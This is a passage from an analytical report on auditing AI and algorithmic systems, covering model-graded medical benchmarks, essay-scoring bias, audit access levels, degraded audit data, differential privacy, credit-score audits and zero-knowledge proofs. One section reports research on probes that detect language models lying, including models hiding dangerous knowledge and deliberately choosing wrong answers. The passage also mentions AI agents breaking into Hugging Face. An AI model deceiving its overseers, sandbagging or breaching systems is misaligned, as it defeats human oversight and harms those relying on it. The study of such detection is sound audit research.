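GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians roughly as well as they agreed with one another, but another grader can do equally well on that measure and still give different scores. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a new run of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, using a grader other than GPT-4.1. The model scored higher on its lowest reasoning setting than OpenAI had reported for its highest. More reasoning should not make a model worse, so the researchers attribute the difference to the grader and decline to compare their scores with published ones. They also tested Gemma-4-31B as a grader, using the settings from their runs, and it agreed with physicians slightly better than the physicians agreed with one another.

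Comparisons made under a single grader are more dependable. *Health-SCORE* (2026) tested a method for improving a model's answers that raised accuracy over an off-the-shelf baseline by 4.2 points with GPT-4.1 as the grader and by 3.8 points with o3. However, closely matched models can change rank when the grader changes. When *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, switched graders, only two of the top three models stayed in the top three. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, sensibly also reports a model's rank under a second grader if the model and the first grader come from the same developer. This is the case for OpenAI's models on HealthBench, where the grader is also an OpenAI model.

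The wording of the criteria also affects scores. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examines HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 conversations. Some of its criteria give full points for doing "at least one of the following", while others require "all of the following". Dixit and Hosseini split these into separate criteria, divided the points among them and graded the same answers again. On the affected conversations, splitting the first kind lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting the second kind raised them by 19. The ranking of six models stayed the same. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that this does not show the original criteria were wrong, because a physician may have meant exactly "at least one".

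OpenAI still relies on tests like these. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26 for GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on HealthBench and MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark the company released in September. In June, OpenAI said the free version of ChatGPT now performed about as well as its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*. An outsider can check the HealthBench part of such a claim only while GPT-4.1 remains available, because GPT-4.1 is the grader and nobody outside the company has a copy of it.

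### When test cases enter the training data

Publishing test cases lets outsiders repeat a test, but it can also make the test's results unreliable, because developers train language models on large amounts of web text that may include any test people can download. This resembles leakage within a study, except that the developer may not know it has happened.

Suppose a model answers 60% of new cases correctly but has memorised the answers to 30% of the cases in a public test. It will get all the memorised cases right and 60% of the others, for a score of 72%. An outsider who repeats the test will also get 72%, which will seem to confirm the inflated score.

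One remedy is to keep adding new cases, as LiveMedBench, another medical benchmark, does every week, so that some will be more recent than a model's training data. The people who run a test can also keep some cases secret, but outsiders then cannot check whether those cases are representative or their answers are correct. A reasonable compromise is to divide the cases at random, publish half and hold back the rest. If a model does much better on the public half, those cases were probably in its training data.

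A developer can train a model to satisfy criteria like HealthBench's, even though the benchmark's questions have no single correct answer to memorise. Farrow and colleagues cite two projects that raised HealthBench scores this way, and evidence that such training can make answers more complete but less factually accurate.

### Agreement in essay scoring

Developers of essay-scoring software usually report how closely its scores match those of human raters. The standard measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

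κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

N is the number of possible scores. Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that got score i from the human and j from the program, and Eᵢⱼ is the number we would expect if the two sets of scores were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) prints the divisor as (N + 1)², but this doesn't change kappa because the divisor cancels out.

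In an invented set of 100 essays scored from 1 to 4, native English speakers wrote 90 and English learners wrote 10.

| Human score | Program gives 1 | Program gives 2 | Program gives 3 | Program gives 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 15 | 30 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

The program's score differs from the human score by one point on 20 essays. Each of these has a weight of 1/9, so the top sum in the kappa formula is 20/9, or 2.22. For the bottom sum, we multiply each row total by each column total and divide by 100. For example, by chance we would expect 10 × 20 ÷ 100 = 2 essays with a human score of 1 and a program score of 4. Weighting and adding all the cells gives 19.56, so kappa is 1 − 2.22/19.56, or 0.89. On a scale in *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025),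 a kappa above 0.81 is "almost perfect".

Now suppose that the ten English learners wrote the five essays that fell from 2 to 1 and five of those that fell from 3 to 2:

| | Native speakers | English learners |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 90 | 10 |
| Scored too high | 5 | 0 |
| Scored too low | 5 | 10 |
| Average error | 0 | −1 point |
| Kappa within the group | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The program marked down every English learner, but they wrote too few of the essays to pull the overall kappa down far.

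An auditor can find this problem by calculating the average error for each group. Dividing that error by the standard deviation of the scores gives the standardised mean difference, which can be compared across tests with different scales. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* also compares students whose essays got the same human score. An auditor should do the same, because otherwise a real difference in essay quality could look like bias.

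These checks require essays with both human scores and group labels. The best-known public collection, ASAP, originally had only texts and scores. Its replacement, ASAP 2.0, has over 24,000 essays labelled by gender, race, disability, economic disadvantage and whether the student is an English learner (*Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, 2026). It extends a related collection called PERSUADE. Trained raters scored the essays in the current version, PERSUADE 2.0, without seeing each other's marks, and a third rater settled disagreements (*Content vs. Form*, 2026). *ArguLens* (2026) notes that the licence covers only non-commercial use, which could hinder a paid auditor.

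*Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* used essays like these to check the human scores. The researchers trained a model to predict each score from the student's demographic details, without the essay. For one writing task, about seeking multiple opinions, the predictions matched the human scores with a kappa of 0.81. The paper describes this as "very high bias", which goes too far, because some demographic groups may have had worse schooling and so write weaker essays. The figure is also surprisingly high for a model that didn't use the essays, so it needs checking on other essays. If it is confirmed, a scoring program could achieve excellent agreement with the human scores on this task largely by inferring students' demographic details.

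### Repeatable tests that measure the wrong thing

A test can give the same result every time and still be poor evidence of whether a system helps anyone. To examine this, Farrow and colleagues took o3's answers to HealthBench questions, had another model insert one medical mistake into each without changing the rest, and graded both versions. Twelve clinical reviewers looked at a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they concluded that the mistake would change the diagnosis or treatment.

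Most often, the mistake did not change the score. Counting ties as half, the original answer outscored the altered one in 60% of pairs, where 50% would mean the scores were no better than chance at identifying the original. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored about the same as the safe version. The grader checks only what is in the criteria, and physicians writing criteria in advance cannot list every wrong dose a model might recommend.

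Checking each claim against search results might help. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs with tied scores and caught about 78% of the inserted mistakes, but the method also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been real errors, since nobody had verified the original answers, but a hospital could not rely on a checker that flags so many claims without having people review them.

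Using several model graders does not solve the problem either, because they can all make the same mistakes. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that rewriting unclear criteria can make model graders agree more with one another without making them agree more with people. On HealthBench, however, the rewriting had little effect on either kind of agreement.

Test conditions may also be easier than real use. *EvidenceAgentBench* notes that accuracy falls sharply when a model has to gather information itself instead of receiving it. A patient at home may not know which symptoms to mention and may not follow good advice.

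The same limits apply in education and lending. An essay-scoring program with a kappa of 1 would reproduce the human raters' scores exactly, but that would not show that students who used it learned to write better. A lender can get identical results every time it tests a model on past loans, but the test measures who repaid, and some borrowers repay by going without things they need. To find out whether these systems benefit people, researchers would have to follow patients, students and borrowers over time and compare them with similar people unaffected by the systems.

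## How much access does an audit need?

Auditors have reached useful findings with very different amounts of material. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights needed only counts of right and wrong decisions to document a disparity in fraud checks. Upstart's monitor needed the company's data, code and repayment records to look for a fairer lending model. Each extra item a company shares can expose trade secrets or personal data, so companies have reason to ask how much an audit needs.

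### The case for more than queries

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors cannot examine a system rigorously if they can only submit inputs and read outputs. A system can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so rare failures are easy to miss. If a model fails on one input in 100,000, an auditor who submits 1,000 random inputs has a 1% chance of seeing a failure. Even if all 1,000 answers are fine, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%. An auditor with the model's parameters can calculate which changes to an input would make a wrong answer more likely, and use this to search for failures. Several of the most effective attacks on closed chatbots began this way, on models whose parameters were public.

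An auditor who can only query a product also cannot tell which part of it produced an answer. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the reply. A developer who knows the test cases can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Asking a language model to explain an answer does not help much, because its explanation often does not match how it produced the answer.

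Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might change its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor who finds no such change in 500 conversations has tested only those conversations. If a probe could not predict from the model's internal calculations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the answers don't depend on the user's politics. But a successful prediction would not show that they do. The chest X-ray studies found that a model can encode a patient's race without its diagnoses depending much on it.

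Auditors can also use material from outside the model. Training data and development records let them trace a fault to the decision that caused it. Internal test results show what the company has already checked, so auditors can check something else.

While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. This is reasonable for performance, since code alone does not show how often a model is right. But an auditor may also want to know what the model predicts, or why it fails.

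Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries show how the actual system behaves and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Their position is compatible with the view that black-box access is insufficient. It is harder to say how much each additional item an auditor receives improves an audit. Casper and colleagues do not measure this in their survey of techniques, many of which are for finding rare failures, but two sets of experiments do.

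### Simulated audits with damaged data

Zaccour and colleagues gave simulated auditors a simple task, measuring the gap between two racial groups, and then made their data worse. One data set covers 25,835 people who left prison on parole in Georgia, and the model predicts who will reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 New Yorkers, and the model predicts who has public health insurance. Each simulation had four steps:

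1. Split the data at random, giving 70% to an imaginary organisation to train its model and 30% to the auditor.
2. Measure the gap on the auditor's full share. This result, with its 95% range, stands in for the truth.
3. Damage the auditor's data and measure the gap again.
4. Repeat with other random splits, 100 in all.

Both models had fairly small racial gaps. The researchers created large ones by reassigning race labels so that 95% of the people with a positive prediction belonged to the disadvantaged group.

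Auditors had one of three kinds of material. Some received only group totals of right and wrong predictions. Others received individual records and either the model's outputs or the ability to query the model. The rest received individual records without outputs, but knew the type of model and its settings, so they could train a copy.

The table gives the share of results that fell within the original 95% range. Except in the last row, the auditor had individual records and could obtain the model's outputs.

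| What happened to the data | Parole, small gap | Parole, large gap | Insurance, small gap | Insurance, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of people removed | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| Least important input removed | 93% | 12% | 61% | 51% |
| 1% of values missing in the disadvantaged group | 95% | 86% | 61% | 49% |
| 5% of values missing in that group | 73% | under 1% | 50% | 5% |
| Artificial records from one common generator | 3% | under 1% | 6% | under 1% |
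| Group totals with moderate random noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This measure is strict, because an estimate can fall outside the original range and still lead the auditor to the right conclusion, especially when the gap is large.

Small samples caused the most obvious mistakes. When the parole model's true gap was −0.07, disadvantaging Black people, over 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 gave a positive gap. An auditor with one of those samples would report that the model slightly disadvantaged white people. For a single fixed model, sampling error alone would produce the wrong sign only about 1% of the time with 1,000 people and 5% with 500. The simulated figures are probably higher because they include variation from retraining the model on each split and from resampling the data.

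Missing inputs made the audit less reliable when the auditor had to run the model on incomplete records. The parole results became unreliable after the researchers removed five to seven of the least important inputs, and the insurance results after only two or three. If the organisation had supplied its original outputs, removing inputs from the file would not have changed the measured disparity. An auditor who wants to measure a disparity should therefore ask for the recorded outputs before arguing over every input.

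Missing values were a bigger problem when they were concentrated in one group. When the researchers deleted values from the model's five most important inputs for the disadvantaged group only, fair models looked biased and very biased models looked somewhat fairer. In summarising the research, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) advises taking a worrying disparity seriously even if the data are imperfect, because incomplete data more often hide disparities. This is sensible general advice, but an auditor should first check whether one group has more missing values than the other.

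Auditors without the model's outputs measured the gap about as well as auditors with them when both used the same number of people. But training a copy of the model used up 70% of their records, and for the parole model they would have needed about 160% more data to match the original results closely. The auditors without outputs also knew the model's type and settings, which outsiders rarely do. The French non-profit La Quadrature du Net worked under harder conditions in 2023, when it rebuilt a fraud-detection model used by France's family allowance fund and tested it on invented people.

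### Why noisy totals worked so well

The noise in the group totals came from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect what an organisation publishes. Adding or removing one person can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the parameter that sets the limit. This factor is 1.65 when ε is 0.5 and 1.05 when ε is 0.05. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. In a table that counts each person once, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 3 people when ε is 0.5 and 28 people when ε is 0.05.

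Here is what that noise could do to the invented hospital model that flags patients for extra care:

| | True count | With ε = 0.5 | With ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, in need and flagged | 240 | 243 | 212 |
| Group A, in need and missed | 60 | 58 | 88 |
| Group B, in need and flagged | 180 | 178 | 208 |
| Group B, in need and missed | 120 | 123 | 92 |
| Gap in true positive rates | −20 points | −22 points | −1 point |

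The last column shows an unlucky draw, in which the noise hides nearly the whole gap. If the hospital had ten times as many patients, the same noise would leave a gap of 18 points, because the noise does not grow with the counts. This fits the simulations, in which samples of 1,000 people needed an ε of about 0.5 for reliable results, while samples of over 5,000 worked with 0.05.

The totals also had the advantage that the organisation calculated them from complete records and the model's real outputs before adding random noise of a known typical size. Missing inputs, by contrast, changed the predictions, and collecting more records with the same inputs missing would not correct the error. The comparison therefore does not show that totals are better than individual records in general. Complete records were also reliable in large samples, and an auditor can do much more with them than with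 totals.

Auditors can use published totals only for comparisons that somebody chose in advance. The researchers who studied the hospital care algorithm could not have found its fault in a table of flagged and unflagged patients by race, because they needed to compare illness across races among patients with the same score. Totals for small groups are also less reliable, since noise that changes a count by three people matters a great deal in a group of 20. Publishing more tables weakens the privacy guarantee, because their ε values add up. Zaccour and colleagues therefore recommend public totals as a minimum, alongside secure access to individual records.

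### Artificial records

Synthetic data are artificial records that a program generates to imitate the patterns in real ones. They let an auditor analyse individual records without seeing those of a real patient or borrower, but they can understate disparities. All four generators that Zaccour and colleagues tried made existing disparities look smaller, and one, PrivBayes, produced data that suggested parity whether the real gap was small or large.

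Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, compared group metrics on real and synthetic versions of several data sets, including COMPAS and one on diabetes, and concluded that synthetic records can support meaningful audits. They also warn that an auditor could reach the wrong conclusion if the synthetic records distort the link between a protected attribute and the outcome. The risk is greatest when the real gap between groups is small. An error of 0.1 might be acceptable when the gap is 0.4, but it could hide or reverse a gap of 0.07.

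One proposal is for an auditor to receive the real records, generate synthetic ones immediately and then delete the originals, so that hackers have less to steal. Before deleting the originals, the auditor could use them to calculate the main gaps, and keep the synthetic records for less critical work.

In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) address the case of a lender that has never recorded race. They combine the lender's file with outside data, such as a census, using a variable found in both, such as occupation. In tests on income, COMPAS and credit data, this produced group metrics close to those calculated from the real data.

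The method requires an assumption about how race relates to the lender's other data. The simplest is that race and savings are unrelated among people with the same occupation. Suppose a lender approves only nurses with high savings, and 60 of 100 white nurses and 40 of 100 Black nurses have high savings. The real gap in approval rates is 20 percentage points. But the lender's file shows only that half of all nurses have high savings, and the census shows only that half of all nurses are Black. Combining the two under this assumption would give both groups an approval rate of 50% and hide the gap.

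The tests were also easier than real use because the researchers made their two files by splitting one data set. A lender's applicants may differ from the people in a census.

An auditor should not rely on synthetic records unless the data holder can show that they preserve the gap being audited. To show that, someone has to measure the gap in the real records, and they could publish those totals with noise added instead.

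### When a look inside the model helps

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied what the auditor could see of the model, how many queries or examples the auditor had, and how much computing power. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network that they trained to do the audit. More computing power meant a larger probe. They gave it three tasks:

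- **Fairness gap:** estimate how far a model's average predictions differ between two groups.
- **Misreported answers:** detect when a developer passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another.
- **Lies:** decide whether a language model's reply is a lie.

For the fairness gap, the table gives the reduction in the average error. For the detection tasks it gives the AUC.

| | Fairness gap | Misreported answers | Lies |
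|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 large language models |
| Seeing more of the model | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | AUC rises by 0.13 with one internal layer, and by 0.01 or less with each further layer |
| More queries or examples | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Little gain beyond about 100 per model | AUC rises by 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them |
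| A larger probe | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 | Little gain beyond the smallest probes | AUC rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 examples |

Queries mattered more than internals for the fairness gap because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor's main difficulty is having too few outputs. Computing power mattered partly because the method uses a neural network, which has to learn how to estimate the gap, while an auditor who just counts approvals in each group needs almost no computing power.

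In the experiment, the developer misreported the model's answer by substituting a similar input that had received the opposite prediction. This made the false answer plausible, and the auditor could not detect it from yes-or-no predictions alone, however many queries it made. Seeing the layer nearest the input helped the auditor detect false answers even after it had seen later layers, probably because that layer retained more information about the input the model had really received. However, the auditor was shown genuine internal calculations for the substituted input. A developer willing to falsify answers might falsify those calculations too, so their authenticity would also need to be checked.

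In detecting lies, access to a model's internal layers and a larger number of examples could partly replace each other. The average AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 examples and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and one layer. The benefit of internal access also depended on the model. With only the text of the reply, the AUC was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral, so an access rule based on tests of Gemma could require too little access for Mistral.

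The probe performed much worse on kinds of lies it had not been trained on. The researchers trained it on models they had instructed to deceive people about simple facts, then tested it on other lies, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question. With the most examples and full access to the internal layers, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, in which a model deliberately chose the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the probe did no better than chance for two of the models.

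More examples often made performance on new lies slightly worse, and more access did the same for some kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe may have learned signs of the instruction to lie, which would be absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor should therefore not treat a probe that scores well on one kind of deception as a general lie detector.

### Measuring, explaining and repairing

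The experiments support Casper and colleagues on some questions and Cen and Alur on others. An auditor needs enough reliable outputs to measure a disparity, and usually outcomes as well. Seeing the model's internal layers adds little to that measurement. A few thousand complete decision records may be more useful than a full copy of the model.

An auditor needs the training data and code to explain a disparity, because a table of errors by race would look the same whether the model had learned from faulty labels, used a poor target variable or received incomplete information about one group. The auditor can look for possible causes in the model's internals, but can often confirm one only by altering the model or its inputs.

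Fixing a model requires still more access, because the auditor has to train alternative models and compare them, as in the studies of hospital care and of Upstart's lending model.

The materials an auditor needs depend on the question being asked, so auditors and companies have room to negotiate access. If a company refuses to reveal its model's internals, an auditor measuring a fairness gap could accept permission to run more queries instead. Extra queries would be of little help to an auditor trying to detect misreported answers.

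Companies can also give auditors deeper access without handing over a copy of the model or data. Casper and colleagues describe a system in which auditors develop tests on mock versions of the model and data, then submit the tests for the company to run on the real ones. Auditors can also work at the company's offices under confidentiality agreements, much as nuclear inspectors visit the sites they monitor.

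### What the experiments leave out

Both sets of experiments assume that someone has already chosen the right thing to measure. The parole auditors knew who had reoffended, and the fairness probe only had to compare predictions. Neither exercise could have revealed that a hospital's algorithm predicted the cost of care when the hospital wanted to identify patients' needs. Finding that out takes documentation or source code, which neither team tested as a form of access. Goyal and colleagues also leave out logs, training data, full access to the weights and the freedom to choose each query based on earlier answers.

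Their auditor had help that a real one would lack. They trained the probe to estimate fairness gaps using 1,155 other models whose gaps they already knew. They labelled lies using a data set whose creators had first established what each model would say under neutral conditions. The results show what an auditor can learn in favourable circumstances, so they are a poor basis for setting an exact number of queries in law.

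Zaccour and colleagues tested only binary predictions and compared only two racial groups at a time. They also degraded the data in only one way at a time, but a real dataset might be small, incomplete and missing important inputs all at once.

None of the experiments took place inside a hospital, school or bank, where an auditor also needs time and cooperation. Goyal and colleagues give a real example from this year, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

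Brundage and colleagues include such conditions in their proposed levels of assurance for the most advanced AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks and mostly accept the company's statements. They can find obvious safety failures, but not a gap between what the documents describe and what staff do. At the next level, they spend months gathering their own evidence and can catch a company that has published only its best test results. The rough cost estimates are $300,000–$600,000 for the lowest level and $1 million or more for the next. An audit of one hospital score could cost much less, but it too would miss a gap between documents and practice if auditors couldn't interview the staff who use the score.

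The table combines the experiments with the cases from health, education and finance. It assumes that the material is genuine and complete.

| Audit question | Minimum materials | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing an applicant's name change the answer? | Query access to the finished product | Whether real applicants in different groups get different results |
| Does the system select one group less often? | Totals of selected and unselected people by group | Whether the groups differ in need or risk |
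| Does it make more errors about one group? | Totals of right and wrong decisions by group, based on later outcomes | Why the errors differ, and whether the outcome is a good measure |
| Does it predict the wrong thing? | The target variable, the stated purpose, and records with a separate measure of what users care about | Whether another target would work better |
| Did leakage inflate the reported accuracy? | Training and testing code, plus the data with patient identifiers and dates | How well the model works elsewhere |
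| Is a reported test score correct? | The evaluation protocol and access to the same model version, or every output with its correct answer | Whether the test reflects real use |
| What caused a disparity? | Training data, code, and the ability to change and retrain the model | Causes outside the model, such as how staff use it |
| Could a less harmful model do the same job? | Past cases with outcomes, the training code, and a limit on acceptable loss of accuracy | How the new model would perform on people whom the old one rejected |
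| Does the model have rare, serious failures? | White-box access, plus records of known failures and attempted fixes | Failures that nobody has thought to look for |
| Do staff follow the system's advice? | Decision records that include staff decisions, plus interviews | Whether following the advice helps people |

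## How can an auditor know that the material is genuine?

An audited organisation may supply unrepresentative data or a model other than the one it uses. Even an honest organisation can export the wrong file or lose records. Access to a model's internals helped detect misreported answers in one of the experiments described above, but most auditors will begin with simpler checks.

### Ordinary checks

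In business accounting, an audit compares a company's records with the activities they represent, as Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. An auditor of an AI system can do the same. Suppose a lender supplies its model and a file of 19,400 loan applications from last year. The auditor could then:

1. Compare the file with operational logs. If the lender's website issued 20,000 application numbers, 600 applications are missing. Suppose the file shows 1,000 refusals among 4,000 applicants in group B, a rate of 25%. If all the missing applications were refusals in group B, the true rate would be 1,600 out of 4,600, or 35%, so the auditor needs to find out what happened to them.
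2. Draw the sample. The auditor picks 300 numbers at random from the log and asks for the full paperwork on each. If 1% of the lender's entries are wrong, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.
3. Match totals to published figures. If the lender offers mortgages, its numbers of applications and refusals should agree with the public mortgage records.
4. Recompute past decisions. The auditor runs the supplied model on the 300 sampled applications and compares the results with the scores that the lender recorded at the time. If all of them match, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model reproduces at least 99% of the lender's past scores.
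5. Talk to people. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues provide separate interview questions for each group involved with a system, including its developers, its users and the people it affects. A loan officer might mention a scoring tool that appears nowhere in the documents.

A mismatch between the recorded score and the auditor's recomputed score can have an innocent cause, such as a model update or a corrected typing error. To recompute a score, the auditor needs the model version, settings and inputs from the day of the decision. Even an expert with much of the code may be unable to reproduce a score, as in the Houston teachers' case.

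The log also belongs to the lender, so a match between the log and the file is weaker evidence than a match with records outside the lender's control. Letters applicants have kept are especially useful because the lender cannot revise them for the audit.

### Credit reports from volunteers

The OpenSCHUFA project collected such records on a large scale. SCHUFA, a private company, holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany and sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. In early 2018 two non-profits, the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, asked people to request their free SCHUFA report and donate a copy. SCHUFA received over 8,000 requests in the first week, according to the foundation's *One week of OpenSchufa* (2018).

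The reports came on paper several weeks later. Donors had to photograph and upload them, and journalists used software to extract the text. Only about 10% of the 30,000 people who requested a report uploaded it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms* (2019). The organisers could not send reminders because, to protect donors' privacy, they had not collected email addresses.

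Journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed about 2,000 of the reports. According to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*, they found that some people had poor scores although SCHUFA held no negative information about them, such as unpaid debts. SCHUFA also kept several versions of its formula in use, and in one case the scores from two versions differed by up to 10%.

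The journalists stressed that the donors were not representative. If 10% of people had poor scores and were three times as likely as everyone else to donate, they would make up 25% of the donors. An estimate from 3,000 donations would therefore be far too high, even though its margin of error would be only about 1.5 percentage points. Collecting more donations would narrow that margin but would not correct the estimate.

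The organisers had planned to appeal to under-represented groups. Open Knowledge Foundation Germany (2018) reported that they dropped the plan because SCHUFA put less information in its free reports after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. The project also did not work out SCHUFA's formula. *Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores* (Kreditwesen, 2018), an article in a German trade journal, attributes this to the project having just under 3,000 records, which were far from representative.

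The finding about versions is more reliable than the others because it compares the same person's scores under different formulas. The organisers' claim that the scoring procedure is "broken" because people without defaults get poor scores is much weaker. A credit score is a prediction, and people with no defaults so far may still differ in how likely they are to default later. Testing the predictions would require data on who later repaid.

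Even an unrepresentative set of donations can help show whether a company's file is genuine. If SCHUFA gave an auditor its scores for a million people, the auditor could look up the donors among them and check that their scores matched the donated ones. Any mismatch would need an explanation, but a complete match would be little evidence that the scores for people unlike the donors were genuine.

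An auditor cannot use the 2018 reports to authenticate today's scores, because SCHUFA replaced its method on March 17, 2026 (Huertas, 2026, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*). SCHUFA also keeps an archive from which it can calculate what someone's score would have been on a past date, and it says this helps to demonstrate that its scoring is reliable. According to banking.vision's *The Schufa shadow database*, a lawyer argues that the archive breaches the GDPR's limits on storing personal data, and AlgorithmWatch's Matthias Spielkamp wants SCHUFA to delete it immediately. An auditor needs old data to recompute old scores, but a random sample of past cases might be enough and would put far fewer people's privacy at risk.

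Kreditwesen reported that SCHUFA objected to the donation campaign from the start, arguing that publishing its formula would encourage abuse and fraud. Cryptography partly addresses this objection, because it lets a company prove certain facts about a model without publishing it.

### Commitments

A commitment is a short string of characters that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. It works like this:

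1. The lender adds a long random number to its model file and keeps the number secret.
2. It runs both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string.
3. It gives the string to the auditor or publishes it.
4. If the lender later shows the auditor the file and the random number, the auditor runs the same procedure and compares the strings.

If anyone has changed even one parameter, the strings will differ. In practice, nobody can find another file that gives the same string, or recover the model from the string. The random number prevents outsiders from testing guesses about what the file contains.

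A lender can commit to a dataset in the same way. The auditor should ask for both commitments before revealing any test cases, since a commitment detects only changes made after its date.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it did a calculation correctly on committed files, without revealing the files. For example, it could prove that a model's approval rates for two groups in a committed dataset differ by less than 5 percentage points. In outline, many of these systems work as follows:

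1. The company commits to the model and the data, and agrees with the auditor on the calculation.
2. The company's software writes every step of the calculation as an equation between whole numbers. To show that 17 divided by 5 is 3 with a remainder of 2, for example, it writes 17 = 3 × 5 + 2.
3. The software combines the equations into polynomials that are identical only if every step is right, and commits to them.
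4. The auditor's software checks whether the polynomials agree at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If there are a billion billion points to choose from, a false calculation has at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing.
5. Random masking hides the numbers used in the check, so the auditor learns the agreed result and almost nothing else.

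*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a system that also covers training. The developer commits to the training data and the finished weights, and proves that training on those data produced those weights. Anyone can then request a calculation on the data or the weights, and the developer returns the answer with a proof.

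The tests of ZKAudit used versions of MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier with a few million parameters. For the full-sized version, proving one training step on one image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. The arithmetic that the proofs require hardly affected accuracy. A classifier trained with this arithmetic on 15,557 photographs of skin diseases was right 38.5% of the time, compared with 39.0% for ordinary training.

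The researchers put the cost of an audit of demographic disparity at $108, for about 84 hours of computing at the rate they used. They ran it on 1,020 pictures of flowers, so the test measured the cost of the calculation but not bias. An audit that required training a film recommender twice cost $8,456.

Other systems prove narrower claims about a finished model. *FairProof*, by Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), certifies that a network treats similar people alike, one customer at a time. It took about four minutes per customer for a tiny network, according to Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, and Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, have since handled much larger ones:

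| System | What the company proves | Largest network | Time to make a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | The network treats people similar to one customer alike | 130 parameters | About 4 minutes |
| FairZK | The gap between two groups is below a calculated limit | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds on a laptop |
| PANDA, from Zhong and colleagues | Small changes to one input cannot change the answer | 2.9 million parameters | About 4–6 minutes |

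FairZK is fast because it doesn't run the model on individual people. It calculates an upper limit on the gap from the model's weights and from population statistics, such as each group's average income. But the limit is very loose. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on the same data. The networks' real gaps between men and women were 13.8, 9.5 and 0.7 percentage points, but their FairZK scores were 98, 57 and 55, on a scale where a real gap cannot exceed 1. A regulator could hardly set a pass mark on a score that is nearly the same for a gap of 9.5 points as for one of 0.7.

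PANDA could help a hospital show that a typing error would not change a patient's predicted risk. PANDA took 23 seconds to make a proof for a small network that sorts medical queries into high and low risk. However, Zhong and colleagues timed a version without the layer that hides the model, and they estimate that adding it would make producing proofs somewhat slower. Each proof covers only one input and others very close to it.

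Most audits of this kind cannot yet cover large language models. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that can prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in 15 minutes. At that speed, a paired test with 1,000 cases in two versions would take about three weeks, even if each answer needed only one run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that proving how a developer trained a model is much harder, because training takes far more computation and often involves randomness.

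### Secure environments

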